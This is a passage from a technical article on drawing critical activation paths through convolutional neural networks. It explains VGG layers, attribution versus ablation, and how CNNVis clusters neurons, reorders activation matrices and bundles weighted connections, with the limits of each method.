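# Visualising critical activation paths through convolutional neural networks

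## What a path through a convolutional network is, and why it cannot be drawn whole

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that turns the pixels of an image into scores for a fixed list of classes, such as "espresso" or "husky". It processes the image through a series of layers, each governed by numbers called weights, which the network learns from labelled images. A critical path is a set of internal units and connections that researchers have chosen as responsible for a prediction. Researchers also call it a datapath, a routing path or a pathway. Drawing such paths is part of interpretability research, which aims to explain how a trained network arrives at its outputs in terms people can understand.

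Every unit in an ordinary convolutional network computes an output for every image, even if that output is often zero, so the image does not follow a single route through the network. A path is a selection from this computation, and a different selection rule can give a different path for the same image.

People want these drawings for practical reasons, such as predicting a network's mistakes. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* describes a hypothetical network, tidier than real ones, in which each unit detects one nameable thing. If its "husky" unit depended on a unit for snow, an engineer could foresee mistakes caused by the background.

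### From pixels to class scores

Simonyan and Zisserman described the family of networks commonly known as VGG, after their research group at Oxford, in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). VGG is the example here because its structure is regular.

The input is a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer has 64 filters. A filter is a small block of weights, 3 × 3 pixels across and as deep as its input. The program lays the filter over one spot of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds up the products and a constant called the bias. Then it moves the filter one pixel along and repeats the calculation with the same weights. The result is a grid of numbers, called a channel or feature map, with high values where the image matches the filter's pattern. The 64 filters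 produce 64 channels.

Each number then passes through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones alone. What comes out is the activation. For channel *k* at position (*x*, *y*), the whole step is

$$a_k(x,y)=\max\Big(0,\; b_k+\sum_{c}\sum_{i,j} w_{k,c}(i,j)\,a_c(x+i,\,y+j)\Big)$$

where *c* runs over the channels of the layer below, and *i* and *j* run over the nine cells of the filter. Later layers do exactly the same sum with channels as their input instead of colours. Stacking widens the view: two 3 × 3 layers in a row cover a 5 × 5 patch of the original grid, and three cover 7 × 7. Wang, Turko and colleagues (2020), in *CNN Explainer*, an interactive teaching tool, describe the usual outcome, in which early layers extract edges and later ones pick out things like car headlights.

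Between some layers, VGG shrinks the grids by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each 2 × 2 block. Five rounds of pooling reduce the side of the grid from 224 to 7, while the number of channels grows from 64 to 512. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The last has 1,000 units, one per class.

The outputs of those 1,000 units are the raw class scores, or logits. A final function, softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

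$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Whether a path is chosen to preserve a class's logit or its probability can affect which channels it contains. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes logits as the evidence for each class, and points out that the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to lower the logits of the other classes. A path that preserves the probability of "husky" may therefore contain channels that only lower the logit for "wolf".

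### Neurons and channels

Strictly, a neuron is one unit at one position in a channel, and it holds a single number for a given image. A channel is the grid of all neurons that share a filter. Papers often use the two words interchangeably.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that their network, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, has 650,000 neurons. This strict count treats each position in each channel as a separate neuron. The fifth convolutional layer alone has 43,264 neurons, in 256 channels of 13 × 13 positions, while all five convolutional layers together have only 1,376 channels. But when the paper explains how it splits the network across two processors, it refers to "kernels (or neurons)", using "neuron" to mean a whole filter.

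Wang and colleagues draw each "neuron" as a square heatmap, so they are using the word to mean a channel. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that set out a programme for tracing small subnetworks by hand, uses it the same way. It describes the link between two "neurons" as a 5 × 5 grid of weights, which makes sense only between channels. *Feature Visualization* distinguishes the two by writing `layer[x,y,z]` for a neuron and `layer[:,:,z]` for a channel.

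So "ten critical neurons" can mean ten numbers or ten entire maps. A method that gives a channel one value per image has to collapse the map, for instance to its average or maximum, and the picture then no longer shows where in the image the channel responded.

### Too many lines

In two successive VGG layers with 256 channels each, every channel of the upper layer takes input from every channel of the lower one. Drawing these connections would take 256 × 256 = 65,536 lines. Each line would represent a 3 × 3 grid of weights, for a total of 589,824 weights.

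There are far more links between neurons than between channels. Each channel at this depth measures 56 × 56, so each layer has 802,816 neurons, and an upper neuron away from the border takes input from 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 lower ones, which makes about 1.8 billion links. A 4K screen has some 8.3 million pixels, so drawing every link would put more than two hundred lines in each pixel, just to show one step of a network with 16 layers of weights. The links all reuse the same 589,824 weights, so a drawing of the links between channels can show every weight, but it loses the neurons' positions.

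Even without the lines, the number of units is a problem. *Learned Features* counts over 5,000 channels in Inception V1, another well-known image classifier. Showing what drives each channel up and down, with four example images for each direction, takes more than 50,000 pictures.

Later methods combine three simplifications. *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) describes CNNVis, a system that groups neurons and reorders their activations. Critical-path methods select the channels that preserve a prediction.

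Grouping replaces many similar units with an average or a few representatives, which discards the differences among them. Ordering leaves the values unchanged, but a single sequence hides similarities between rows that it cannot place side by side. Selection removes everything below a cut-off, including the combined effect of many small parts.

Ordering is the mildest of these, since the original order of the channels carries almost no information. Krizhevsky and colleagues call it "of course arbitrary", although it has a small effect in their network because one operation scales each channel's activation by those of its neighbours in the list. Nearly all the VGG networks omit that operation.

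Selection is riskier, because the omitted inputs can together outweigh the ones drawn. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of a neuron's 2,304 inputs add 1 each to its sum, and the other 2,294 add 0.01 each. A drawing of the ten strongest looks convincing, but it shows 10 units of input and omits almost 23. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, usually look at the largest weights first and admit that they do not know how much the many small ones matter.

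### Pictures that stand for a channel

A label such as "channel 143" doesn't show what the channel responds to, so most drawings put an image in the channel's box. One way to get this image is to run a large set of photographs through the network and cut out the pieces that activate the channel most, called top-activating patches. These patches have the advantage of being real images, but real images contain things that occur together. *Learned Features* observes that if the top patches all show a dog with a tennis ball, it is unclear whether the channel responds to the dog, the ball or both.

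Synthesised feature images avoid that confusion. The program starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step so that the chosen channel's activation rises:

$$\text{img}^*=\arg\max_{\text{img}}\sum_{x,y}h_{n,x,y,z}(\text{img})$$

Here *h* is the activation in layer *n*, channel *z*. Everything in the finished image is there because it raised the activation. The image shows an extreme case, and usually only one. For one unit in *Feature Visualization*, the plain synthesised image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. More varied syntheses and a check against photographs, including one of a spoon, pointed to fur texture instead.

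Without constraints, the same procedure produces noisy patterns that strongly activate the channel but don't look like anything recognisable. *Feature Visualization* relates these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly, often invisibly, so that the network misclassifies them. Adversarial examples interest people who draw paths because the original and altered images look alike but get different predictions, so their activations must diverge somewhere between the pixels and the class scores.

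No single picture can represent a polysemantic channel, which responds strongly to several unrelated patterns. The standard example, from Olah and colleagues, is a unit in Inception V1 that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They found no subtle feature that the three have in common. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the line drawn between them stands for 25 possible connections, and its thickness doesn't show which of them is active. Researchers still treat this as an open problem, and *PURE* (2024) proposes a method for splitting such units into purer features.

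### What a line stands for

A line between two channels can stand for a fixed weight, a contribution on one image, or an effect measured by intervening. Drawings of all three look alike, so they are easy to confuse.

The weight is a property of the trained network and is the same for every image. Activity in the earlier channel excites the later one if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. One line summarises nine or twenty-five weights, which can differ in sign from place to place. For example, a single line cannot show that the car detector described by Olah and colleagues responds to wheels at the bottom of its window and to car windows at the top.

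Weights are also misleading across more than one layer. Voss and colleagues multiply the weights of adjacent layers to see how distant channels interact, and show where this fails. Some channels in Inception V1 respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other. A boundary detector in a later layer combines such channels in both orientations, so fine texture excites it by one route and inhibits it by another. The two routes cancel in the multiplied weights and the connection nearly disappears, although the influence can be strong on an actual photograph. As one remedy, they suggest looking at the gradient for a particular example.

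The drawing then shows attribution instead of weights. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) defines attribution as assigning credit or blame to the input features. Path methods also score internal units. Between adjacent layers, the simplest score is the weight times the activation. Across several layers, researchers use gradient attribution, which scores a unit by how fast the output would change with a tiny change in the unit's activation. Some versions multiply this gradient by the activation.

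An intervention means changing something and running the network again. In ablation, the most common kind, researchers remove a channel or set it to zero and record the effect on the output. Another kind is editing a weight. Olah and colleagues make this the test of their approach, because someone who understands a small subnetwork should be able to predict what an edit will do.

A made-up unit shows how much these readings can differ. It has three inputs and no bias. Its weighted sum is 2 + 0 − 6 = −4, so the ReLU sets its output to zero.

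| Input | Activation | Weight | Weight × activation | Gradient | Change in output after ablation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | +0.5 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | −3 | −6 | 0 | +2 |

B has the largest positive weight, but it contributes nothing on this image. A's contribution is positive, but the inputs sum to −4, so the ReLU outputs zero. The gradient is zero for all three inputs because no tiny change can raise the sum above zero. C's weight and contribution are both negative, so either column shows that it inhibits the unit. Only ablation measures the size of its effect on the output, which rises by 2 without C, not by the 6 that its contribution might suggest.

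Ablation also has a weakness. Zero is only one of the values a channel could be set to, and if the channel is active on every real photograph, setting it to zero puts the network into a state that no photograph would produce.

Interventions also give "critical" two testable meanings. A path is sufficient if it alone preserves the prediction, and necessary if removing it destroys the prediction. Suppose two channels each add 5 to the score for "husky", and the score for "wolf" is 3. Either channel is sufficient, and neither is necessary, because 5 is still more than 3. If the score for "wolf" is 8 instead, both channels are necessary and neither is sufficient, because "husky" wins only with the full 10.

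The first situation could easily arise in real networks. *Learned Features* reports results from Network Dissection, a method that compares the areas where a channel responds most strongly with areas that people have labelled by hand. In a VGG network trained on ImageNet, the method identified 95 channels for dogs, 91 of them in one layer of 512. The threshold was low, an overlap of just over 4 per cent, and channels for different breeds or body parts are not interchangeable. Still, with so many dog channels, several different sets might each be enough to keep the answer "husky", and a drawing of one set does not show that the others exist.

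## 2005 to 2016: grouping neurons and reordering their activations

The most literal way to draw a network is a node-link diagram, with a dot for every neuron and a line for every connection. Tzeng and Ma (2005), in *Opening the Black Box*, drew small networks this way more than a decade before CNNVis. Each network had a layer of inputs, one hidden layer and an output, with no convolutional layers, and was used for tasks such as picking out the brain in a medical scan or spotting spam.

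Tzeng and Ma wanted thicker lines for more important connections. The raw weight is a poor guide, since a large weight into a hidden neuron means little if the weight from that neuron to the output is tiny. So they multiplied the two weights. To summarise many data points at once, they also divided by the total for the hidden neuron, so that the relative contribution of input *i* through hidden neuron *j* to output *o* is

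$$r_{ijo}=\frac{|w_{ij}\,w_{jo}|}{\sum_k |w_{kj}\,w_{jo}|}$$

In the formula as printed, the second weight is the same in every term, so it cancels. A hidden neuron that barely affects the output can therefore still have thick lines running into it. Tzeng and Ma also sized each hidden neuron's dot by a separate estimate of its contribution, which makes the thick lines somewhat less likely to mislead the viewer.

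They checked one drawing, of a network that finds boundaries in the scan, by removing the four hidden neurons that looked least important. Classification then took 15 per cent less computation, and the result changed by only about 0.5 per cent.

The drawings worked less well for the spam filter, which had 82 inputs, each standing for a term in the email, and 100 hidden neurons, with 8,200 lines between the two layers. The dots still showed, for example, that "free" and "need" were important words, but Tzeng and Ma acknowledged that larger networks made the picture cluttered and hard to study. To address this, they added a separate panel showing only the inputs, ordered by how often each word appeared in spam. This panel is readable, but it doesn't show the paths from input to output.

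### Neurons as points on a map

Another option is to show which neurons behave alike instead of drawing lines. *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (Rauber, Fadel and colleagues, 2016) draws each neuron of a layer as a point and places similar neurons close together.

They ran 2,000 test images through a network, which gave each neuron a list of 2,000 activations. For every pair of neurons they computed Pearson's correlation *r*, which is 1 if two lists rise and fall together, −1 if one rises exactly as the other falls, and 0 if there is no linear relation. They defined the distance between neurons *i* and *j* as

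$$d_{ij}=1-|r_{ij}|$$

Multidimensional scaling then arranged the points on a plane so that the distances between them matched these values as closely as possible. In convolutional networks, Rauber and colleagues applied this only to the fully connected layers, so each point was a single neuron and no feature map had to be collapsed.

In one experiment, Rauber and colleagues used a convolutional network for handwritten digits whose last hidden layer has 512 neurons. They coloured each neuron by how well it separated images of the digit 8 from all the others. The best neurons for this were scattered across the plane before training but lay next to each other afterwards. With photographs of house numbers, they coloured each neuron by the digit it was best at separating, and the neurons formed compact patches, roughly one per digit. They placed the points without using the digit labels.

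This is some evidence that neurons with similar activations have similar functions, but it is weaker than it looks because both the positions and the colours come from the activations. Two neurons with nearly identical activations will be about equally good at separating 8s, and will also land in nearly the same place. The patches show that training produces groups of correlated neurons, but not that the next layer uses the neurons in a group in the same way.

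The map can also mislead because two dimensions are usually too few to preserve the distances among hundreds of neurons, so some neurons appear next to others they don't resemble. Rauber and colleagues advise users to measure the quality of a projection and discard the poorly projected parts.

### How CNNVis builds its groups

CNNVis, from the same year, also draws lines, but between groups of neurons. Liu and colleagues designed it over twelve months with six deep-learning experts, three of whom were co-authors. They saw Tzeng and Ma's drawings as an example of what goes wrong with a large network.

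The main network used to test CNNVis has ten convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. It sorts small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, into ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. CNNVis simplifies such a network in several steps.

The program groups the layers first. It merges each convolutional layer with the ReLU that follows it, because the experts cared about the activations and not the sums before them, and it starts a new group after each pooling layer. The ten convolutional layers fall into four groups of two, two, three and three. The first view shows one layer from each group and hides the other six until the user expands the groups. Liu and colleagues also considered merging neighbouring layers whose activations vary by similar amounts. The grouping would then have depended on how the trained network behaves and not only on its design, but pooling layers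 are easier to use.

Next come the neurons, by which CNNVis means channels: the convolutional layers of the test network have between 96 and 512 of them. The program runs every training image through the network and records one activation per channel and image. A large training set may have millions of images, so it then averages over each class. If class $c_i$ has $N_i$ training images $s_1^{(i)}, s_2^{(i)}, \ldots$, the average activation of neuron *n* on that class is

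$$\bar a_n(c_i)=\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i}a_n\big(s_j^{(i)}\big)$$

Each neuron now has one average per class. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in 10 classes, so for a layer of 512 channels this step reduces 25.6 million activations to 5,120 averages.

The program then clusters these lists with one of two standard methods. With K-means, the user chooses the number of clusters, K. The program starts with K provisional centres, assigns each neuron to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its neurons (the centroid), and repeats the last two steps until little changes. MeanShift doesn't require the number of clusters in advance. It repeatedly moves each point towards the average of the points within a distance set by the user, and points that arrive at the same place form a cluster. A larger distance gives fewer clusters.

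A cluster can have hundreds of neurons, so CNNVis represents it with a few that are close to the centroid. The neurons that fit the cluster badly are therefore the least likely to be chosen. One of the experts found such a neuron, a detector of colour patches in a cluster that mostly contained detectors of black-and-white patterns, and dragged it into a different cluster.

### Packing the image patches

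By default, each cluster appears as a large rectangle filled with image patches, one for each neuron. The program finds the five patches that activate a neuron most and shows the top one. More important neurons get larger patches, and the user chooses whether importance means average activation, maximum activation or contribution to the final result. Changing this setting can change which neuron's patch takes up the most space.

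Fitting patches of different sizes into the smallest possible rectangle is computationally hard. According to Liu and colleagues, the best existing algorithm packed 15 rectangles in under a tenth of a second but took more than an hour for 25. They therefore split the cluster repeatedly until each piece is small enough for this exact algorithm to pack quickly. A treemap, which divides a rectangle into smaller ones with chosen areas, gives each piece its own region, and the algorithm packs the patches within it. This is faster than packing all the patches at once but may waste some space in the full rectangle.

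### Putting similar rows side by side

Patches show what a neuron responds to most, but not how it responds to the other classes. In the first prototype, a neuron's size showed its activation, and the experts complained that they couldn't compare neurons across classes. Liu and colleagues therefore added an activation matrix for each cluster, with one row per neuron and one column per class. Each cell's colour shows that neuron's average activation for that class. The experts liked the matrix, but any groups within the cluster were hard to see because similar rows could be far apart.

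The fix was to reorder the rows so that neighbours are as similar as possible. If $\pi^{-1}(r)$ is the index of the neuron in row *r*, and the cluster has *N* neurons, the program looks for the order that gives

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{r=1}^{N-1}\mathrm{sim}\big(n_{\pi^{-1}(r)},\,n_{\pi^{-1}(r+1)}\big),\qquad \mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The similarity between two neurons is the cosine of the angle between their rows. The program multiplies the rows entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by the lengths of both rows. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so the similarity ranges from 0, when no class activates both neurons, to 1, when their rows are proportional.

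Take four made-up neurons and three classes. In their original order, the table looks like this:

| Neuron | Cat | Car | Ship | Similarity to next row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.107 |
| b | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.235 |
| c | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.346 |
| d | 1 | 9 | 1 | |

The similarities add up to about 0.69. Neurons *a* and *c* both prefer cats, and *b* and *d* both prefer cars, but the rows alternate and the pattern is easy to miss. Four rows have 24 possible orders, or 12 if an order and its reverse count as one, since they get the same score. The best of them is *a, c, d, b*:

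| Neuron | Cat | Car | Ship | Similarity to next row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.991 |
| c | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.346 |
| d | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.985 |
| b | 0 | 8 | 2 | |

The total is now about 2.32. The numbers in the table are the same, but the cat neurons form a block above a block of car neurons, and the low similarity between *c* and *d* marks the boundary.

CNNVis reorders only the rows. If each cluster had its own order of classes, an expert comparing two clusters would have to look for "truck" in a different column each time. With the columns fixed, however, related classes may stay far apart. In the standard order of the CIFAR-10 labels, automobile is second and truck is last, so a neuron that responds to both shows up as two separate patches of colour. Reordering the columns wouldn't change the order of the rows, because a cosine doesn't depend on the order in which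 the products are added.

### What it costs to find the best order

Finding the best order is a version of the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. In their survey *Matrix Reordering Methods for Table and Network Visualization*, Behrisch, Bach and colleagues (2016) explain that each row is a city and similar rows are close together, so a shortest route passes through similar rows one after another.

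Trying every order is hopeless beyond a dozen or so rows, because 20 rows already have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Liu and colleagues use the Held-Karp algorithm, which avoids much of the repetition. Suppose the program has already placed the rows in some set *S* and the last of them is *j*. The order of the earlier rows no longer affects what comes next, so the program needs to remember only the best score for that set and that last row:

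$$F(S,j)=\max_{i\in S\setminus\{j\}}\Big[F(S\setminus\{j\},\,i)+\mathrm{sim}(i,j)\Big]$$

The algorithm starts from sets of one row, which score zero, and works up to the full set. There are $2^N$ sets, up to $N$ choices for the last row and up to $N$ for the row before it, so the running time grows as $O(2^N N^2)$. For 10 rows this is about 100,000 steps, compared with 3.6 million possible orders. For 20 rows it is about 420 million steps, which is still feasible. But clusters in CNNVis can have hundreds of neurons, and even 200 rows would take about $6 \times 10^{64}$ steps, which is infeasible.

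So the program divides a large cluster into sub-clusters, using a method that finds tightly connected groups in a graph. It then runs Held-Karp on each sub-cluster and combines the results into one order. Running Held-Karp on twenty sub-clusters of ten neurons takes only about two million steps in total.

The shortcut does not guarantee the best overall order. Suppose the program splits the four neurons above into {*a, c*} and {*b, d*}. The orders *a, c* and *c, a* score the same, so the scores within the pair don't determine which neuron should be next to the other pair. The same is true of *b* and *d*. If the program joins the pairs as *c, a, b, d*, the total is 2.08 instead of 2.32. Both blocks are still visible here, and the loss is small. It could be larger if the split separates neurons that belong together, because only the rows at the ends of two sub-clusters can then become neighbours.

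Even the true optimum has limits, because the score includes only the similarity between adjacent rows. For example, five neurons might respond to two classes, with each neuron leaning a little more towards the second class than the one before. If their rows point in directions 22.5 degrees apart, neighbouring neurons have a similarity of 0.92, but the first and last have a similarity of zero. A viewer might mistake this smooth sequence for one group.

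### Other algorithms, other patterns

CNNVis displays one ordering of each matrix, and Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a single before-and-after picture in which clusters emerge. A different algorithm might have produced a different pattern. Behrisch and colleagues open their survey with a matrix of ten rows, first in random order and then as three algorithms arrange it. Row 7 lies between rows 8 and 3 in one arrangement, at the edge next to row 1 in another, and between rows 5 and 6 in the last. A reader who assumed that neighbouring rows were related would draw a different conclusion about row 7 from each arrangement.

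Some of these differences come from the algorithms' different objectives. Algorithms that put similar rows together tend to produce blocks. The Cuthill-McKee algorithm, which is designed to keep all the filled cells close to the diagonal, tends to produce a band there, which can appear even if there is no structure inside it. The barycentre heuristic tends to push clusters into the top-left and bottom-right corners. According to the survey, researchers have not agreed on a single objective to maximise when ordering rows and columns, and some algorithms introduce visual artefacts.

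The survey tested 35 algorithms on 150 graphs and obtained 4,348 usable matrices out of a possible 5,250. Behrisch and colleagues attributed the remaining faulty results, such as orders with missing or repeated rows, to problems with the algorithms' settings. All of these matrices describe networks, with the same items along both sides. A table of neurons against classes has different items on each side, and the survey leaves the visual patterns in such tables to future work. Many of the algorithms apply to both kinds of table, however, and both present the same basic difficulty. Three years later, Behrisch, Schreck and Pfister (2019) presented *Guiro*, a system that helps users choose a reordering, and treated the difficulty as a question of trust.

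The CNNVis objective has a maximum for every table, even one of random numbers, so reordering random rows will also bring the most similar ones together and may produce what look like blocks. A simple check would be to shuffle the values within each column, reorder the rows again and compare the two pictures. If the blocks are just as clear in the shuffled table, those in the real table are weak evidence of structure in the network.

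### What averages and cosines hide

Cosine similarity ignores the overall strength of a neuron's response. The rows (9, 1, 0) and (90, 10, 0) have a similarity of exactly 1, although the second neuron is ten times as active. The matrix still shows this difference by colour, because the similarity measure affects only the order of the rows.

The clustering step uses a different measure of similarity, which can group neurons differently. K-means normally uses straight-line distance, by which the weak cat neuron (9, 1, 0) is about 82 units from the strong cat neuron (90, 10, 0) but only 12 from a car neuron (0, 8, 2). It may therefore put the weak cat neuron in a cluster with the car neuron rather than with the strong cat neuron. The reordering can't repair this, since it only moves rows within a cluster.

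Cosine similarity is also high for neurons that share a steady background level. The rows (10, 10, 11) and (11, 10, 10) peak in different classes, but their cosine similarity is 0.997. Their Pearson correlation, which first subtracts each row's average, is −0.5. The cosine is undefined for a neuron whose row is all zeros, because the formula divides by zero. *Interactive Demo*, a 2016 workshop paper on CNNVis by Liu, Shi and colleagues, mentions some neurons that gave zero on every class.

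The measure used by Rauber and colleagues ignores the sign of the correlation, so two neurons with perfectly opposite behaviour are at distance zero and share a point on the map. This makes sense for finding neurons that carry the same information, since either one is enough to predict the other, but less sense for drawing paths, where it matters which of the two was active.

Averaging over a class loses more information than either measure, because it happens before any comparison. A neuron averages 5 whether it outputs 5 on every image of the class or 10 on half of them and 0 on the rest. The CNNVis matrix shows only this average, while Tzeng and Ma's older drawings kept some of the lost information by also colouring each input by its standard deviation, a measure of spread.

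In the house-number network, Rauber and colleagues found that each digit's images formed two separate clusters in the last hidden layer, one for dark digits on a light background and one for light digits on a dark background. Neuron 460 responded to 3s on a light background, but averaging its activation over all 3s would make it look like a neuron that responds less strongly to 3s in general. The split also seems to have affected accuracy. Rauber and colleagues processed the images to show only edges, which removes the difference between the two kinds, and retrained the same networks. Accuracy rose by 0.65 percentage points in the convolutional network and by 3.96 points in a simpler, fully connected one.

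Averages are a particular problem when tracing paths. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 10 on dark 3s and 0 on light ones, and another does the reverse. If dark and light 3s are equally common, each neuron averages 5 on the class. If their averages also match on the other classes, their rows are identical, so CNNVis will treat them as identical even though they are never active on the same image of a 3. The visualisation would show a single group that responds to 3s, although the network has two alternative routes.

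All of this grouping depends on an assumption that Liu and colleagues state but don't test: "We assume that neurons with similar activations have similar roles." The misplaced colour detector is a small piece of evidence against this assumption. The algorithm grouped it with the black-and-white detectors because their class averages were similar, but its image patches showed that it detected something else.

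A more basic reason to doubt the assumption is that a neuron's activation depends on its incoming weights, while its effect depends on its outgoing weights. Two neurons could have identical activations on every image while one raises the score for "husky" and the other lowers it. They would have the same row pattern in the activation matrix and belong to the same cluster, even though removing them would have opposite effects. CNNVis shows the outgoing weights only in the lines between clusters, which it bundles to keep them readable. Later work removed whole groups of neurons to see what they do.

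## 2016 to 2017: bundling connections, and what experts found

CNNVis groups the neurons of each layer into clusters and draws the connections between the clusters. In an early version, Liu and colleagues drew every connection as its own curve, and the experts complained about the clutter. They then tried the standard remedy of bundling curves that run close together on the screen. This reduced the clutter somewhat, but the bundles mixed strong connections with weak ones. The experts cared most about large weights, positive or negative, because inputs with large weights have more effect on the next layer. The final version therefore bundles connections by weight.

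### How the bundling works

The program first measures how strongly each input cluster connects to each output cluster. The obvious measure is the average weight, but it can mislead. Suppose only two connections run between a pair of clusters, one with a weight of +0.8 and the other with −0.8. Their average is zero, so the drawing would show no connection where there are two strong ones. CNNVis keeps two averages instead:

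$$\vec w_{ij}=\big[\,w_{ij}^{\text{pos}},\;w_{ij}^{\text{neg}}\,\big]$$

Here $w_{ij}^{\text{pos}}$ is the average of the positive weights between input cluster *i* and output cluster *j*, and $w_{ij}^{\text{neg}}$ is the average of the negative ones. In the example they are +0.8 and −0.8.

Averaging the positive and negative weights separately still doesn't show how many weights have each sign. For example, one weight of +0.8 and 99 weights of −0.1 give averages of 0.8 and −0.1, but the weights add up to −9.1.

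Next, the program looks for biclusters. A bicluster is a set of input clusters and a set of output clusters in which every input cluster connects to every output cluster. The search goes as follows:

1. Find the largest average in absolute value, $w_{\max}$.
2. Select all connections whose average of the same sign is within a tolerance τ of it, so that for positive weights $|w_{ij}^{\text{pos}}-w_{\max}|<\tau$.
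3. Find the biclusters among the selected connections.
4. Remove the connections in those biclusters and start again, until $w_{\max}$ falls below a threshold.

The user sets both the tolerance and the threshold.

For step 3, Liu and colleagues used Apriori, an algorithm best known for finding products that shoppers often buy together. Each input cluster can be treated as a shopping basket, and the output clusters it connects to as the products in it. Apriori builds large sets of products from small ones, since a set can't be common if part of it is rare. CNNVis keeps the closed sets, which are those that would appear in fewer baskets if any product were added.

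Here is a made-up example with three input clusters (A, B and C) and three output clusters (X, Y and Z). Each cell gives the positive and the negative average.

| | X | Y | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +0.80, −0.10 | +0.76, −0.05 | +0.20, −0.62 |
| B | +0.78, −0.12 | +0.74, −0.08 | +0.15, −0.58 |
| C | +0.75, −0.20 | +0.72, −0.10 | +0.25, −0.15 |

With a tolerance of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5, the program starts from the largest average, +0.80, and selects the positive averages above 0.70, which are the six in columns X and Y. All three baskets contain both X and Y. Neither {X} nor {Y} is closed, because adding the other column loses no basket. The closed set is {X, Y}, so the first bicluster is {A, B, C} with {X, Y}. After the program removes those six connections, the largest remaining average in magnitude is −0.62. It selects A–Z and B–Z, which form a second bicluster, {A, B} with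 {Z}. Only C–Z is left, and its average of 0.25 is below the threshold, so the search stops.

CNNVis draws each bicluster as a small rectangle between the two layers and links every cluster in the bicluster to it. The first bicluster needs five links instead of six, and a larger one with ten input and ten output clusters needs 20 instead of 100. Green and red areas in the rectangle show the proportion of positive and negative connections, revealing some of what the averages hide. The program hides connections with small weights unless the user asks for them.

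The tolerance affects the picture a good deal. With a tolerance of 0.03 in the example, the six connections of the first bicluster end up in four separate biclusters, although no weight has changed. In step 4, as Liu and colleagues describe it, the program removes a connection together with both of its averages. As a side effect, a pair of clusters with averages of +0.8 and −0.8 could be grouped by its positive average and then never by its equally strong negative one.

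### Deeper and wider networks

Liu and colleagues tested CNNVis in case studies with members of their expert team. In one, an expert compared variants of the CIFAR-10 network to see how depth and width affect it. The original, with ten convolutional layers, misclassified 11.33 per cent of the test images. A version with seven misclassified 11.94 per cent, and one with twenty misclassified 14.77 per cent.

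The expert found many more "impure" clusters, whose top image patches come from different classes, in the last layers of the seven-layer network than in those of the original. He concluded that a network without enough depth often can't separate similar classes such as cars and trucks. This is plausible, but the error rates are weak support for it. They differ by 0.61 percentage points, or 61 images out of 10,000, and Liu and colleagues give only one error figure for each network. Retraining both networks from different random weights might change a gap of this size.

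In the twenty-layer network, the expert noticed several consecutive layers in which almost all the lines were green. The inputs to these layers come from ReLUs, so they can't be negative. If the weights are positive too, the sums are mostly positive, and the next ReLU passes them on unchanged. Such a layer is close to linear, and a chain of linear layers can do no more than a single one. He concluded that these layers were redundant and might be hurting performance.

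This inference depends on seeing the signs of many weights at once, which the bundled view shows well. But Liu and colleagues don't report removing those particular layers and retraining the network. The ten-layer network does better with half the layers, which fits the explanation. The same result could occur if the deeper network were harder to train, and the depth comparison lists only test errors, which aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

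To vary the width, the expert multiplied the number of channels in each layer by 4, 2, 0.5 and 0.25. Loss, which training is meant to reduce, measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels.

| Channels per layer | Test error | Training loss | Testing loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| × 4 | 12.33% | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| × 2 | 11.47% | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Original | 11.33% | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| × 0.5 | 12.61% | 0.34 | 0.40 |
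| × 0.25 | 17.39% | 0.65 | 0.53 |

The fourfold network fits its training images almost perfectly and does worse on new ones, which is the usual sign of overfitting. The table shows this without any visualisation, but CNNVis helped the expert guess where the excess neurons were. In the early layers, several neurons had the same image patch and very similar activations, while the later layers looked much like those of the original network. He said CNNVis could help him decide which layers to narrow.

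Nobody reports narrowing only the early layers, though. The original network is narrower everywhere, so its lower error doesn't show that they were the problem. In the narrowest network, the expert found a neuron with similar activations for cars and trucks in a cluster otherwise represented by trucks. This reasonably illustrates why the network confuses the two classes, but the evidence comes from only one neuron.

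In all of these comparisons, the networks and their errors existed before the expert opened the visualisation, so he was explaining known results, which is easier than predicting new ones.

### The training run that failed

The other case study comes closer to a real test. The expert who had supplied the original network wanted to train it with a different loss function, the hinge loss. For two classes, with a correct label *t* of +1 or −1 and a network output *o*, it is

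$$\ell(o,t)=\max(0,\;1-t\,o)$$

so there is no penalty once the output has the right sign and is at least 1 in size. Training got stuck at a loss of around 2.0, far from good accuracy. The expert had already spent a long time printing out debugging information, and had given up.

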